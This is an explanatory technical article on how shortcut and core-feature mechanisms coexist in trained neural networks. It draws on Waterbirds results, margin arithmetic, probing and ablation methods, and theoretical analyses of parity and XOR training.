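# How shortcut and core mechanisms coexist inside one trained network

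## What does it mean for a network to hold a shortcut and a core mechanism at once?

A neural network learns a task by adjusting its weights until its outputs match a set of labelled examples. This procedure does not specify which property of the examples the network ends up detecting. Training data often contain shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in those data but do not determine it. For example, most photographed cows stand on grass, so a network can label most cow pictures correctly by detecting grass, but it will then get a cow on a beach wrong. The animal itself is the core feature, which determines the label even when the data change. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped many such failures together in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* and pointed out that ordinary testing cannot expose them, because test images from the same source as the training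 images carry the same cue.

A network that fails to recognize a cow on a beach may have learned nothing about cows, or it may have learned quite well what a cow looks like but still give the grass too much weight. Because both cases produce the same wrong answer, researchers have to examine the network's mechanisms to tell them apart. These are the weights, neurons or attention heads (units that move information from one part of the input to another) that compute a cue and pass it on to the output.

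### Birds on the wrong background

A widely studied example is Waterbirds, an image collection from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of one set of photographs and pasted them onto scenery from another. The label is the type of bird: seabirds and waterfowl such as gulls and mallards count as waterbirds, all others as landbirds. The background shows either water (ocean or a natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set 95% of the waterbirds sit on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The counts for the 4,795 training images, from a table in *ExMap* (2024), are these:

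| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The shortcut and the core feature point to the same label in the majority groups, which are landbirds on land and waterbirds on water. They conflict in the minority groups, which are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. The agreement rate, *p*, is the share of training examples on which the shortcut points to the correct label. Here it is (3,498 + 1,057) / 4,795, or 0.95.

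A classifier that uses only the background would get all 4,555 majority images right and all 240 minority images wrong. Its accuracy would be 95% on average but 0% in each minority group. Because the average hides this failure, researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where a model does worst.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on a large collection of general photographs, on Waterbirds. After one pass through the training images, it reached 93.8% average test accuracy and 6.7% worst-group accuracy, close to what a network using only the background would get. After 300 passes, it reached 97.3% and 60.0%, although by then it classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Their average weights each group by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that set, so getting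 40% of them wrong lowers average accuracy by less than half a point.

The test set has equal numbers of each bird type on both backgrounds. Without the weighting, the agreement rate falls from 0.95 in training to 0.5 in testing. This is a distribution shift, a change between training and test data, and it would reduce the background-only classifier's accuracy from 95% to 50%.

A network can learn to recognise the birds and still misclassify many minority images because the background overrides what it has learned. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 on their own version of Waterbirds and measured a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. When they tested the same network on birds against plain grey, worst-group accuracy rose to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% reached by a network trained only on birds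 against grey. Even when every training image had the matching background, so that nothing in the data penalised the shortcut, the network scored 94% on the grey images, compared with 38.4% on the ordinary test images. These networks were first trained on general photographs, so some of their skill with birds may predate Waterbirds, but Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results on other data with networks they trained from scratch.

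### Logits and margins

Before computing probabilities, a classifier gives each class a raw score called a logit. It predicts the class with the highest logit. With two classes, the margin is the correct class's logit minus the other class's logit. If a picture of a gull yields a logit of 4 for "waterbird" and 1 for "landbird", the margin is 3. A negative margin means the prediction is wrong.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, model a network as the sum of two subnetworks, one that responds only to the shortcut and one that responds only to the core feature. The core subnetwork always pushes towards the correct label, with strength *c*, the core margin. The shortcut subnetwork pushes with strength *s*, the shortcut margin, towards whichever label the shortcut indicates. The total margin is *c* + *s* on a majority example and *c* − *s* on a minority example. With *c* = 2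 and *s* = 3, majority examples get a margin of 5 and minority examples a margin of −1, so the network is wrong on every minority example even though its core subnetwork pushes towards the correct label on all of them. Qiu and colleagues assume this split based on experiments with small networks, and whether it holds in larger ones is an empirical question.

### Present, used, separate

Saying that a network "has" the core feature can mean that the information is present in its activations, that the network uses this information to produce its answer, or that a distinct set of components computes it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers have confused these meanings, for instance by concluding that a network needs information because the information is present. Each claim requires a different kind of experiment,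 with its own limitations.

Researchers test for presence with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property such as bird type from the activations of one layer while the network stays frozen. High accuracy on fresh images shows that the property is recoverable from that layer, but low accuracy is ambiguous, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), because the information may be missing or the probe may be too simple to extract it. On ordinary Waterbirds images, a probe for bird type could reach 95% by relying on the background, so Kirichenko and colleagues, like Qiu and colleagues, fit their probes on data in which all groups are equally common. Permanently replacing the network's final layer with the refitted one is a repair method called last-layer retraining. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper on robot-control models, calls a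 property weakly decodable if a probe works only on data like its training data, and strongly decodable if the probe still works, without refitting, after the experimenter changes the relevant factors in the input.

A network may not use information that a probe can recover from its activations, even when the probe is highly accurate. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer, which processes an image as a series of patches, to count objects. In the final layers, probes on the object patches recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those activations with ones from an image containing a different number of objects didn't change the network's answer. In the middle layers, probes on the same patches did poorly, but replacing the activations did change the answer. Probe accuracy can therefore overstate or understate how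 much activations matter to the output. One remedy, amnesic probing, deletes the information the probe found and then measures the network's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites it for the finding that ordinary probe accuracy need not track importance to the task.

Amnesic probing is a special case of ablation, the standard test of whether a network uses a component. The experimenter removes the component, or replaces its output with zero or with its average over the training data, and runs the network again. If accuracy on some group changes, the component affected the network's predictions for that group. The size of the change is a less reliable measure of how much the component contributes, and it doesn't show what the component computes. Ablation can understate the contribution, as in work cited by Hu and colleagues where later components partly compensated for a removed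 attention head, by an amount that varied between inputs. It can also overstate the contribution, since a sudden removal may disrupt everything downstream. Similarly, in zebra finches, acutely silencing one song region of the brain disrupts singing at once, whereas birds with a permanent lesion there recover.

Redundancy can also hide shortcuts that a network uses. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analyses a linear classifier that adds up a core signal and several shortcuts. Suppose the core signal has strength 3 and each of two shortcuts has strength 2. When both shortcuts agree with the label, the margin is 7. Reversing either one lowers the margin to 3, so the answer is still correct, but reversing both lowers it to −1. An experimenter who altered one cue at a time would see no change in the prediction and might conclude that the classifier uses neither shortcut. Alavi reports the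 same effect in an image network trained to separate cats from dogs with four planted cues. He edits the inputs, not the network's components, but the same arithmetic applies to two components that carry the same cue.

Testing the claim about distinct components requires a subnetwork, which is a subset of the network's components that runs with the rest removed or held constant. Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, look for subnetworks in BERT, an early language model, by pruning. They give each attention head and feed-forward layer an on/off switch, and an optimiser turns off a target share of them while keeping the predictions as close as possible to those of the full model. If the predictions stay close, the remaining components are sufficient for the behaviour on the test data. Other subsets might also be sufficient, and the full network may behave differently from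 any of them. Bhaskar and colleagues pruned one BERT model twelve times, changing only the random seed and switching off half the components each time. All twelve subnetworks scored within 3 points of the full model on ordinary test sentences. On one type of deliberately misleading sentence, the full model scored 33.0%, while the subnetworks ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%.

The subnetwork a search finds also depends on the inputs used to guide it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares subnetworks extracted from the same language models using different input sets. The connections common to all of them recovered 71.4% of the full subnetwork's accuracy in a model with 70 million weights, but 13.7% in one with 1.4 billion. A distinct mechanism also need not be confined to one part of the network. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) divided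 image networks into six blocks of layers, then trained some blocks on clean data and others on data with a shortcut, using Waterbirds among other data sets. No single block accounted for the loss of accuracy. A shortcut subnetwork could still exist in these networks, but it would have to run through much of their depth.

### A switch, a sum or a stack

Suppose that at some point in training a network has a working mechanism for each cue. In a switch, the core mechanism then replaces the shortcut, and the output depends on the core mechanism alone. Researchers have used this picture, called competing subnetworks, to explain grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and much later, quite abruptly, starts to get new ones right. Bhaskar and colleagues predict from it that the competing subnetworks share no components, and that the smallest part of the network that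 matches its full performance shrinks when generalisation sets in.

In a parallel sum, both mechanisms contribute to the output and their logits add, as in the two-part margin of Qiu and colleagues. Kirichenko and colleagues report a sign of this on Waterbirds, where the logits for an image are close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone. This result is consistent with a parallel sum, but it does not establish that separate components of the network produce the two parts.

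In a stack, the core mechanism takes the shortcut's output as its input, as Bhaskar and colleagues propose for the word-overlap heuristic in BERT. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) presents a hypothesis that divides neurons into core and shortcut neurons, and connections into those within each kind and those between the two kinds. In these terms, a stack needs the connections between the two kinds, which a parallel sum can do without.

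Ablating the shortcut components should therefore affect minority-group accuracy differently in each case:

| Picture | Margin on a minority example | Minority-group accuracy after ablation of the shortcut components |
|---|---|---|
| Switch, once complete | *c* | Unchanged, because the output no longer depends on them |
| Parallel sum | *c* − *s* | Rises, because the margin goes up to *c* |
| Stack | Depends on the shortcut's output | Falls, because the core mechanism loses its input |

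Each outcome has more than one possible explanation. Unchanged accuracy may come from a finished switch, or from a second set of components that carries the same shortcut. Hu and colleagues describe a similar case in mice, where the movement-planning area in one hemisphere soon recovered its activity after researchers briefly silenced it, and only silencing both hemispheres prevented the recovery. A parallel sum can also leave accuracy unchanged if *c* already exceeds *s* on every image, so the experimenter has to measure margins as well. A fall may reflect general damage, so the experimenter also needs to test the effect of removing the same number of other components. A rise is convincing only if the experimenter identified the shortcut components by some method other than checking whose removal helps the minority groups, because that check selects for a rise.

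The value used to replace a mechanism's output also matters. In the Waterbirds training set, 74% of the images have a land background, so the average output of a shortcut mechanism that pushes equally hard in both directions favours "landbird" by about 0.48*s*. Replacing the mechanism's output with this average would raise the margin of a waterbird on land only from *c* − *s* to *c* − 0.48*s*, but would raise that of a landbird on water from *c* − *s* to *c* + 0.48*s*.

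## Does a network drop the shortcut once it has learned the core feature?

A network that has replaced the shortcut with the core feature can give the same answer on every test example as one that adds the two together, so telling them apart requires examining the weights. This is hard with photographs because nobody can write down which combination of pixels makes a bird, and many image networks have been trained on other pictures before the experiment starts. In 2024, Qiu and colleagues avoided both problems by training small networks from scratch on strings of plus and minus ones, using short formulas they chose as the shortcut and the core feature. The networks kept the shortcut after learning the core feature when the shortcut agreed with the label on 90% of training examples, but it faded when the agreement was about 60%.

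### Strings with known features

Each input is a string of +1s and −1s in three parts. A core function computes the label from the first part, a shortcut function computes a cue from the second, and the third is random noise. With probability *p*, the procedure draws a random string whose cue matches the label, and otherwise it draws one whose cue does not. Apart from the core function and the cue, nothing in the string predicts the label.

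The experiments use two kinds of function. A parity function multiplies its signs together, so it gives +1 when the number of minus ones is even. The parity of (+, −, −, +) is +1, and changing any one sign makes it −1. Knowing three of the four signs therefore gives no information about the parity, so a network cannot learn the function piece by piece. A staircase function adds up products of growing length, *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ and so on, and gives +1 if the total is at least zero and −1 otherwise. For (+, −, +) the terms are 1, −1 and −1, which total −1, so the function gives −1. The first sign alone predicts the result better than chance, and a network can learn the terms one after another.

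A function's degree is the number of signs it uses. The computation needed to learn a parity grows exponentially with the degree, while for a staircase it grows only polynomially. Qiu and colleagues gave the shortcut a lower degree than the core feature (4 against 10 for parities, 7 against 14 for staircases) and set the agreement rate to 0.9. Their standard network has two layers and 100 hidden neurons. They trained it with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples, and drew fresh strings for every batch, so the network could not succeed by memorising a fixed training set.

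They tracked training with two measures. The first is the correlation between the network's predictions and a feature, computed on strings where the shortcut and core features agree as often as they disagree. It is 1 if the prediction always matches the feature and 0 if it matches half the time, so a core correlation of 0.9 means 95% accuracy. The two features are independent on these strings, so a network that follows only the shortcut has a shortcut correlation of 1 and a core correlation of 0. Likewise, any network with a core correlation of 1 has a shortcut correlation of 0, whether it has deleted the shortcut or merely outweighs it.

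The second measure, the decoded correlation, can separate those two cases. Qiu and colleagues froze the hidden layer, fit a new last layer on balanced strings to predict either the core feature or the shortcut, and computed the correlation between its predictions and that feature on other strings. Because this kind of probe cannot show whether the network's output depends on a feature, they also tracked the weights.

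### What stays after the core feature arrives

On the parity strings, the network's output first follows the shortcut almost completely, and the core feature emerges only later. At an agreement rate of 0.9, the decoded shortcut correlation stays high long after the core feature emerges. The incoming and outgoing weights of the neurons that compute the shortcut also stay high. Adding a penalty on large weights to the training loss did not change this.

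The trained networks still put substantial last-layer weight on the shortcut after learning the core feature. In the parity networks, the average weight to the output was 1.53 from a core neuron and 0.97 from a shortcut neuron. In the staircase networks, the averages were 1.38 and 0.77. The average shortcut weight was therefore between half and two thirds of the average core weight, which is why refitting only the last layer can do so much to remove the shortcut's influence. These averages alone do not determine the two margins, since a neuron's effect also depends on how strongly it fires.

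When Qiu and colleagues lowered the agreement rate to about 0.6, the network still learned the shortcut, but the decoded shortcut correlation fell and the total weight on the shortcut neurons shrank as it learned the core feature. At both rates, the network stopped improving on the shortcut at about the point where its core correlation overtook its shortcut correlation, but the shortcut correlation then fell only at the lower rate.

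The agreement rate *p* also affects whether the network learns the shortcut first. At the start of training, how strongly a network is pushed towards a feature depends on how hard the feature is to detect and how well it predicts the label. In the calculation by Qiu and colleagues, the push towards the shortcut carries an extra factor of 2*p* − 1, which is 0 when the shortcut is uninformative and 1 when it is perfect. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition of the same form for a different model, in which the network behaves as though it were linear in its weights. There the shortcut subnetwork learns faster if the shortcut's strength times 2*p* − 1 exceeds the core feature's strength. The shortcut must therefore be more than 1.25 times as strong as the core feature at *p* = 0.9, and more than five times as strong at *p* =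 0.6.

A network learns the core feature more slowly once it has learned the shortcut, because it already gets the majority examples mostly right and they contribute little to further learning. Suppose one part of the network already predicts as well as the shortcut allows and the rest has learned nothing yet. Qiu and colleagues show that the gradient towards the core feature is then 4*p*(1 − *p*) times what it would be without a shortcut, where *p* is the agreement rate. This factor is 0.96 at *p* = 0.6, 0.36 at 0.9 and 0.04 at 0.99. In the experiments, the delay was small up to an agreement rate of about 0.8 and then rose steeply, with a sharper bend than in the formula.

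Even at an agreement rate of 0.99, the network eventually learned the core function perfectly, as long as it kept receiving fresh strings. With a fixed set of 20,000 parity strings, many runs ended with a low core correlation when the agreement rate and the shortcut's degree were both high, so those networks never reached the point where they could have dropped the shortcut.

In the staircase runs, unlike in the parity runs, the network learned both features at the same time. How well it learned each one depended on that feature's difficulty and on the agreement rate. Methods that stop training early to find minority examples assume that the network has learned only the shortcut by then, and they did poorly on such data.

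### Two groups of neurons

Each input position belongs to a known feature, so a hidden neuron's incoming weights show which feature it responds to. Qiu and colleagues called a neuron a shortcut neuron if its larger weights late in training were on the shortcut positions, and a core neuron if they were on the core positions. This rule would sort the neurons of any network into two groups, so the evidence for a real division is how the weights changed during training. Almost all shortcut neurons gained large weights on the shortcut positions early and kept them to the end. The neurons that later became core neurons did not gain large shortcut weights early. They started with no particular focus and slowly built up weight on the core positions.

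Qiu and colleagues partly explain why the shortcut neurons did not convert. Each of these neurons fires only when its weighted input is positive. If its weights on the core positions are small compared with its weights on the shortcut positions, the core positions never affect whether it fires. They prove that the gradient on those small weights is then zero, assuming that the core part of the network responds with equal strength to every string. Such a neuron can no longer learn the core feature, but it still takes up part of the network's capacity. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a small enough network might have too few free neurons left to learn the core feature at all.

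They also looked for the division in a four-layer network trained on staircases of degree 10 and 14 at an agreement rate of 0.9. They sorted the neurons one layer at a time, starting from the input. Core neurons took their input mainly from core neurons in the layer below, and shortcut neurons mainly from shortcut neurons. The two features therefore ran through the network along separate paths, as a parallel sum requires. A stack would have had strong connections from one group to the other. This is one deeper network, and the published plot covers a random selection of neurons from its third layer.

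### When minority examples become vanishingly rare

Qiu and colleagues proved results about particular moments in training and used experiments to study the periods between them. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) mathematically followed a two-layer network from its random starting weights to the end of a training run, with both layers learning at once. Their inputs are strings of *d* signs. The label is −*x*₁*x*₂, the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two signs, which is +1 when they differ. The third sign is the shortcut, and it matches the label with probability *p*. A single neuron can detect the shortcut by reading the third sign, but neither of the first two signs alone carries any information about the label.

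The proof divides training into phases. At the start, some neurons push the prediction against the shortcut because their shortcut weight and output weight have conflicting signs. A very short first phase removes these conflicts. In the second phase, the shortcut weights grow exponentially, and the core weights grow at a comparable percentage rate but from a much smaller base. The push on a shortcut weight does not depend on how large that weight already is, whereas a neuron is pushed towards XOR only to the extent that its weights already point in the right direction. By the end of this phase, the sign of the output is the sign of *x*₃. Majority examples have a positive margin, and minority examples have a negative margin of about the same size.

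The third phase takes up most of the run. Each example affects the weights in proportion to the probability that the network still gives to the wrong label. The majority examples now have large positive margins, so their influence fades. As a result, the shortcut weights grow more slowly and the core weights almost stop growing. Minority examples still have large errors and could help the network learn the core feature, but they are too rare to have much effect.

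Their main theorem applies when the share of minority examples, 1 − *p*, shrinks faster than 1/log *d* as the strings get longer. In that case, after a number of steps proportional to log *d* divided by the learning rate, accuracy tends to 100% on majority examples and 0% on minority examples. A network that had learned nothing would score 50% on each group, so these networks are systematically wrong on the minority. Margalit Glasgow had already proved that a network can learn XOR in about the same number of steps when there is no shortcut. Their theorem does not cover longer training, so it does not conflict with the networks of Qiu and colleagues that learned the core feature at an agreement rate of 0.99 after a long delay.

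### A fixed share of minority examples

In most data sets the minority share is a fixed number, such as the 5% in Waterbirds. The first two phases of the proof still apply, so an XOR network begins by relying on the shortcut alone at any fixed agreement rate above one half. In the third phase, however, the shortcut weights grow past the level at which majority and minority examples balance, and then shrink. As they shrink, they hold back the core weights less.

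LaBonte and Muthukumar used simulations to test whether a network drops the shortcut, with strings of 100 signs, ten hidden neurons and batches of 5,000 examples. When the minority share was large enough, several neurons picked up the core feature at around step 500. Neurons with large core weights had small shortcut weights and vice versa, so the ten neurons had divided into two groups with no overlap. A larger minority share left more neurons in the core group. The shortcut weights fell from their peak but did not disappear, even at the largest minority shares. In companion runs with 50 neurons, margins on minority examples became positive at large minority shares, and the networks eventually classified both majority and minority examples perfectly. Accuracy alone would suggest that such a network had switched completely to the core feature.

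A simplified calculation for one neuron, with a shortcut weight and a core weight that starts out tiny, gives an estimate of when the core feature comes to dominate. If the shortcut is right on a fraction *p* of examples, the shortcut margin settles at ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) while the core weight is still close to zero. At *p* = 0.9 this margin is ln 9, or 2.20, and the network gives 90% probability to the label that the shortcut indicates, which matches how often the shortcut is right. Majority examples, where the shortcut is right, make up 0.9 of the data, and each pulls on the weights with strength 0.1, the probability given to the wrong label. Minority examples make up 0.1 of the data and each pulls with strength 0.9, so each group pulls with a total strength of 0.09. The two pulls cancel on the shortcut weight, which stops changing, but add up to 0.18 on the core weight, which keeps growing.

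In this model the core weight's growth rate is that sum multiplied by the shortcut margin:

*R* = 2*p*(1 − *p*) ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

At *p* = 0.9 this is 0.18 × 2.20, or about 0.40. At *p* = 0.99 it is 0.0198 × 4.60, or about 0.09. The core weight grows exponentially at rate *R* until it reaches the shortcut weight, whose size is the square root of the shortcut margin. If the core weight starts at *w*₀, the crossing comes at time

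*τ* = ln(√(ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))) / *w*₀) / *R*

where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The table works this out for *w*₀ = 0.001, which is roughly the starting value in the simulations with 100 signs, and for their learning rate of 0.05. The 0.95 row has the agreement rate of Waterbirds.

| Agreement rate | Shortcut margin before the core feature grows | Growth rate *R* | Crossing time *τ* | Steps at learning rate 0.05 |
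|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 33 | 660 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.40 | 18 | 370 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.28 | 27 | 530 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.09 | 84 | 1,690 |

The step counts start when the shortcut weight reaches its plateau, so they exclude the time needed to get there. Raising *p* from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the wait about four and a half times as long, mainly because the minority examples become ten times rarer. As *p* approaches 1, the growth rate goes to zero and the crossing happens later and later, which fits the theorem for vanishing minority groups.

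The formula puts the crossing later at 0.6 than at 0.9, although Qiu and colleagues found that a weak shortcut hardly delays the core feature. This mismatch arises because the model simplifies by setting the neuron's output weight equal to its shortcut weight, and the core weight can grow only as fast as that output weight allows. A weak shortcut therefore slows the growth of the core feature in the model, whereas in a real network other neurons can build up output weights of their own. The formula is more reliable at high agreement rates, where the shortcut weight is large, than near one half.

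At the crossing, the neuron's margin on minority examples also turns from negative to positive, because that margin is proportional to the core weight minus the shortcut weight. The shortcut weight is then still close to its plateau or somewhat below it. The network therefore starts to get minority examples right while the shortcut still pushes towards the wrong answer, as expected from a parallel sum when *c* first exceeds *s*. The shortcut remains after that, which is consistent with the training loss being lowest at a positive shortcut margin as long as the core margin is finite.

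LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that the shortcut leads early in training and that minority accuracy collapses when minority examples become vanishingly rare. They derived the crossing time for a single idealised neuron that carries both features, so their derivation cannot explain why neurons specialise. For a fixed minority share, the evidence that neurons separate into two groups and that the shortcut survives comes from simulations. Qiu and colleagues also assumed the split, and thought it would be especially difficult to prove that the subnetworks remain separate.

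### How far the split holds

The later paper *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* assumes that separate shortcut and core subnetworks exist early in training. In its analysis, gradient descent on the whole data set at once mainly trains the shortcut subnetwork, while SGD on small batches mainly trains the core one. Its experiments use images of handwritten digits in red or green, where the label depends on whether the digit is below 5, and colour is the shortcut. The network learned the colour quickly, and the digit became dominant only later. Smaller batches reduced the bias towards colour, and adding random noise to the images increased it. These results are evidence about the balance between the two features, but they cannot confirm that the subnetworks are separate, because the theory assumes this.

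The learning rate also affects how much a network relies on the shortcut. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained networks on the parity data of Qiu and colleagues with an agreement rate of 0.9 and tested them at 0.5. Larger learning rates gave higher test accuracy and made neurons in the last hidden layer more selective for the core feature. They attribute the effect to minority examples that the network gets wrong with high confidence, which strongly influence the weights when the learning rate is large. The result shows that the shortcut is weaker but not whether it disappears, since average selectivity for the core feature can rise while the shortcut survives in a few neurons.

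The choice of optimiser can determine whether neurons specialise. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared SGD with Adam, a widely used method that scales each weight's update separately. On the strings of Qiu and colleagues, networks trained with Adam learned the core feature better. The paper also analysed a simpler problem with two informative inputs, one that a network can use through a linear rule and one that needs a nonlinear rule. With plain gradient descent, every neuron learned to use only the first input. With Adam, the neurons settled into three directions, and in two of them each neuron gave equal weight to both inputs. This problem doesn't test shortcuts, because neither input is misleading. But it shows that a network can learn two features without assigning them to separate neurons, and that the disjoint groups found with SGD may partly result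 from the choice of optimiser.

The data also favour a split, because the shortcut and the core feature occupy different positions in both sets of strings, so a neuron can specialise by ignoring some of its inputs. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that real data may not separate the features this way. Even when the input does separate them, the network can mix them later. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) describes networks trained on images that combine a photograph of an object, which determines the label, with a handwritten digit, which is the shortcut. The two cues stayed apart in the network's internal feature maps, which preserve the layout of the image. The next layer averaged each map over all locations, so the inputs to the final layer mixed the two cues.

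The paper measures how much a network's predictions depend on the core feature alone. A network trained on pictures whose digits don't predict the label scores close to 100%, while the network trained with the shortcut scored 69.9%. Refitting the last layer on balanced data raised this to 81.6%, still well below the network trained without the shortcut, because a last layer cannot separate cues that have already merged in its inputs. The ten-neuron simulations have no averaging step that would merge the cues, and their two groups of neurons stay separate up to the output.

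Shortcut and core features are even harder to separate in language. Qiu and colleagues point to MultiNLI, where a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, and CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. In both, the misleading cues are words that also contribute to the meaning, and deleting a negative word can change what a sentence means. No part of the input contains only the shortcut, so a neuron cannot exclude the shortcut just by not responding to certain positions.

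## Why does training keep both, and what does the sum do under a shift?

Networks trained on strings of signs kept the shortcut after they had learned the core feature, and the training loss is one reason. Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. With two classes and a margin *m*, that probability is σ(*m*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*m*)), so the loss falls as the margin grows but never reaches zero. A shortcut that agrees with the label on most training examples raises the margin on those examples, so it can lower the loss even when the core feature already gives the right answer on every example.

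### The best shortcut margin for a given core margin

Suppose the margin is *c* + *s* on every majority example and *c* − *s* on every minority example, as Qiu and colleagues assume. At an agreement rate *p*, the average loss is

*L* = −*p* ln σ(*c* + *s*) − (1 − *p*) ln σ(*c* − *s*)

For a fixed *c* this curve has a single minimum in *s*, at the point where the pulls of the two groups on the shortcut cancel:

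*p* σ(−*c* − *s*) = (1 − *p*) σ(−*c* + *s*)

Each side is a group's share of the data times the probability that the network gives to the wrong label there. Writing *k* for *p*/(1 − *p*) turns the condition into a quadratic equation in e^*s*, and its positive root gives

*s* = ln( ½ [ (*k* − 1)e^(−*c*) + √( (*k* − 1)²e^(−2*c*) + 4*k* ) ] )

With no core signal, *c* is 0 and the best *s* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the log-odds that the shortcut is right. LaBonte and Muthukumar found the same value for the plateau of their idealised neuron. As *c* grows, the terms containing e^(−*c*) vanish and *s* falls towards ½ ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is half its starting value. At an agreement rate of 0.9 the numbers are these:

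| Core margin *c* | Best shortcut margin *s* | Majority margin | Minority margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 2.20 | −2.20 |
| 1 | 1.57 | 2.57 | −0.57 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 3.28 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 1.12 | 5.12 | 2.88 |
| Limit | 1.10 | – | – |

Qiu and colleagues remark that the loss is lowest as *c* goes to infinity, and that *s* then goes to zero. The claim about *s* does not follow from their loss. For large *c* the loss is close to e^(−*c*) [*p*e^(−*s*) + (1 − *p*)e^*s*], and the bracket is smallest when *s* is half the log-odds of *p*, however large *c* becomes. At infinite *c* the loss is zero for any finite *s*, so *s* = 0 is no better than other finite values. The ratio *s*/*c* does go to zero, which may be what they had in mind. The correction strengthens their main finding, since the best shortcut margin stays well above zero however long training lasts.

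A theorem about a simpler model gives the same limit. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) analyses a linear classifier trained with this loss on linearly separable data. The weights grow without bound in the max-margin direction, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible for weights of a given size. Their components perpendicular to that direction converge to the values that minimise an exponential loss on the support vectors, the examples with the smallest margin. Suppose the core input equals the label and the shortcut input is +1 or −1. The max-margin direction then uses only the core input and every example is a support vector, so by the theorem the shortcut weight converges to exactly half the log-odds.

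The remaining shortcut still slows learning of the core feature, though less than before. Qiu and colleagues give the push towards the core feature, relative to training without a shortcut, as 2*p*σ(−*c* − *s*)/σ(−*c*). At an agreement rate of 0.9, this is 0.36 when *c* is 0 and 0.55 when *c* is 2, and it levels off at 0.60 as *c* grows.

The minority margin in the table changes sign at *c* = ½ ln(2*k* − 1), which is 1.42 at an agreement rate of 0.9 and 2.64 at 0.99. In this model, the network with the lowest loss gets every minority example wrong below that value. Above it, the network gets every example right despite the leftover shortcut, and no change in the agreement rate can reduce its accuracy. Weight decay, a loss too small to drive further learning, and gradient noise also influence how much of the shortcut remains.

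### When some examples are harder than others

Real networks that have learned the core feature still lose accuracy when the agreement rate changes, because the core margin differs between examples. A distant bird behind reeds gives weaker evidence for "waterbird" than a gull in full view, so the background has more influence on the prediction.

Suppose that both labels are equally common and that, among examples with the same label, the strength of the core evidence is unrelated to whether the shortcut agrees with the label. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of a label given both cues are then the log-odds given the core evidence plus the log-odds given the shortcut. For the label that the shortcut indicates, the shortcut term is +ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that the shortcut agrees with the label. No other rule has a lower error rate or cross-entropy on the training distribution.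 *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) calls cues that are independent in this way complementary, and credits an earlier use of the sum of logits to Jiang and Veitch. The sum is correct only if each score is calibrated, so that predictions with log-odds of 2.20 are right 90% of the time. If the cues share information beyond the label, the sum can count it twice.

The shortcut's full log-odds enter this sum because a calibrated score does not understate how reliable the core mechanism is. The factor of one half applied when the core mechanism was right every time but could give only a finite margin, so its score understated its reliability.

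As an illustration, suppose the core evidence is a calibrated log-odds score, positive when it favours the correct label, and normally distributed with mean 3 and variance 6. (Calibration requires the variance of such a normal score to be twice its mean.) The score is negative on 11.0% of examples, so a network that used only the core feature would be wrong that often. A network that used only the shortcut would be wrong on 10% of examples at an agreement rate of 0.9.

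Now add the shortcut's 2.20. On majority examples the mean of the total rises to 5.20 and errors fall to 1.7%. On minority examples the mean falls to 0.80 and errors rise to 37.2%. The training distribution contains nine majority examples for each minority example, so the overall error is 5.2%, about half of what either cue achieves alone. If the agreement rate changes and the network keeps adding 2.20, the result is quite different:

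| Agreement rate at test time | Errors with the core score alone | Errors with the sum fixed in training | Errors with the shortcut's log-odds refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11.0% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| 0.5 | 11.0% | 19.4% | 11.0% |
| 0.1 | 11.0% | 33.6% | 5.2% |

The fixed sum beats the core score alone when the shortcut agrees with the label on more than about 74% of test examples. Below that, a network that did not use the shortcut would do better.

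The core mechanism is equally good in every row. A probe for the core feature, fitted on balanced data, would reach 89% accuracy in both groups, while the network's accuracy on the minority group is 63%. A model can therefore compute the core feature well and still fail under a shift. The network misclassifies a minority example exactly when the core score is below 2.20, which means the core evidence alone would give the correct label a probability below 90%. In about 70% of these failures, the core score is still positive and so favors the correct label. The network still classifies minority examples with strong core evidence correctly, even at an agreement rate of 0.1.

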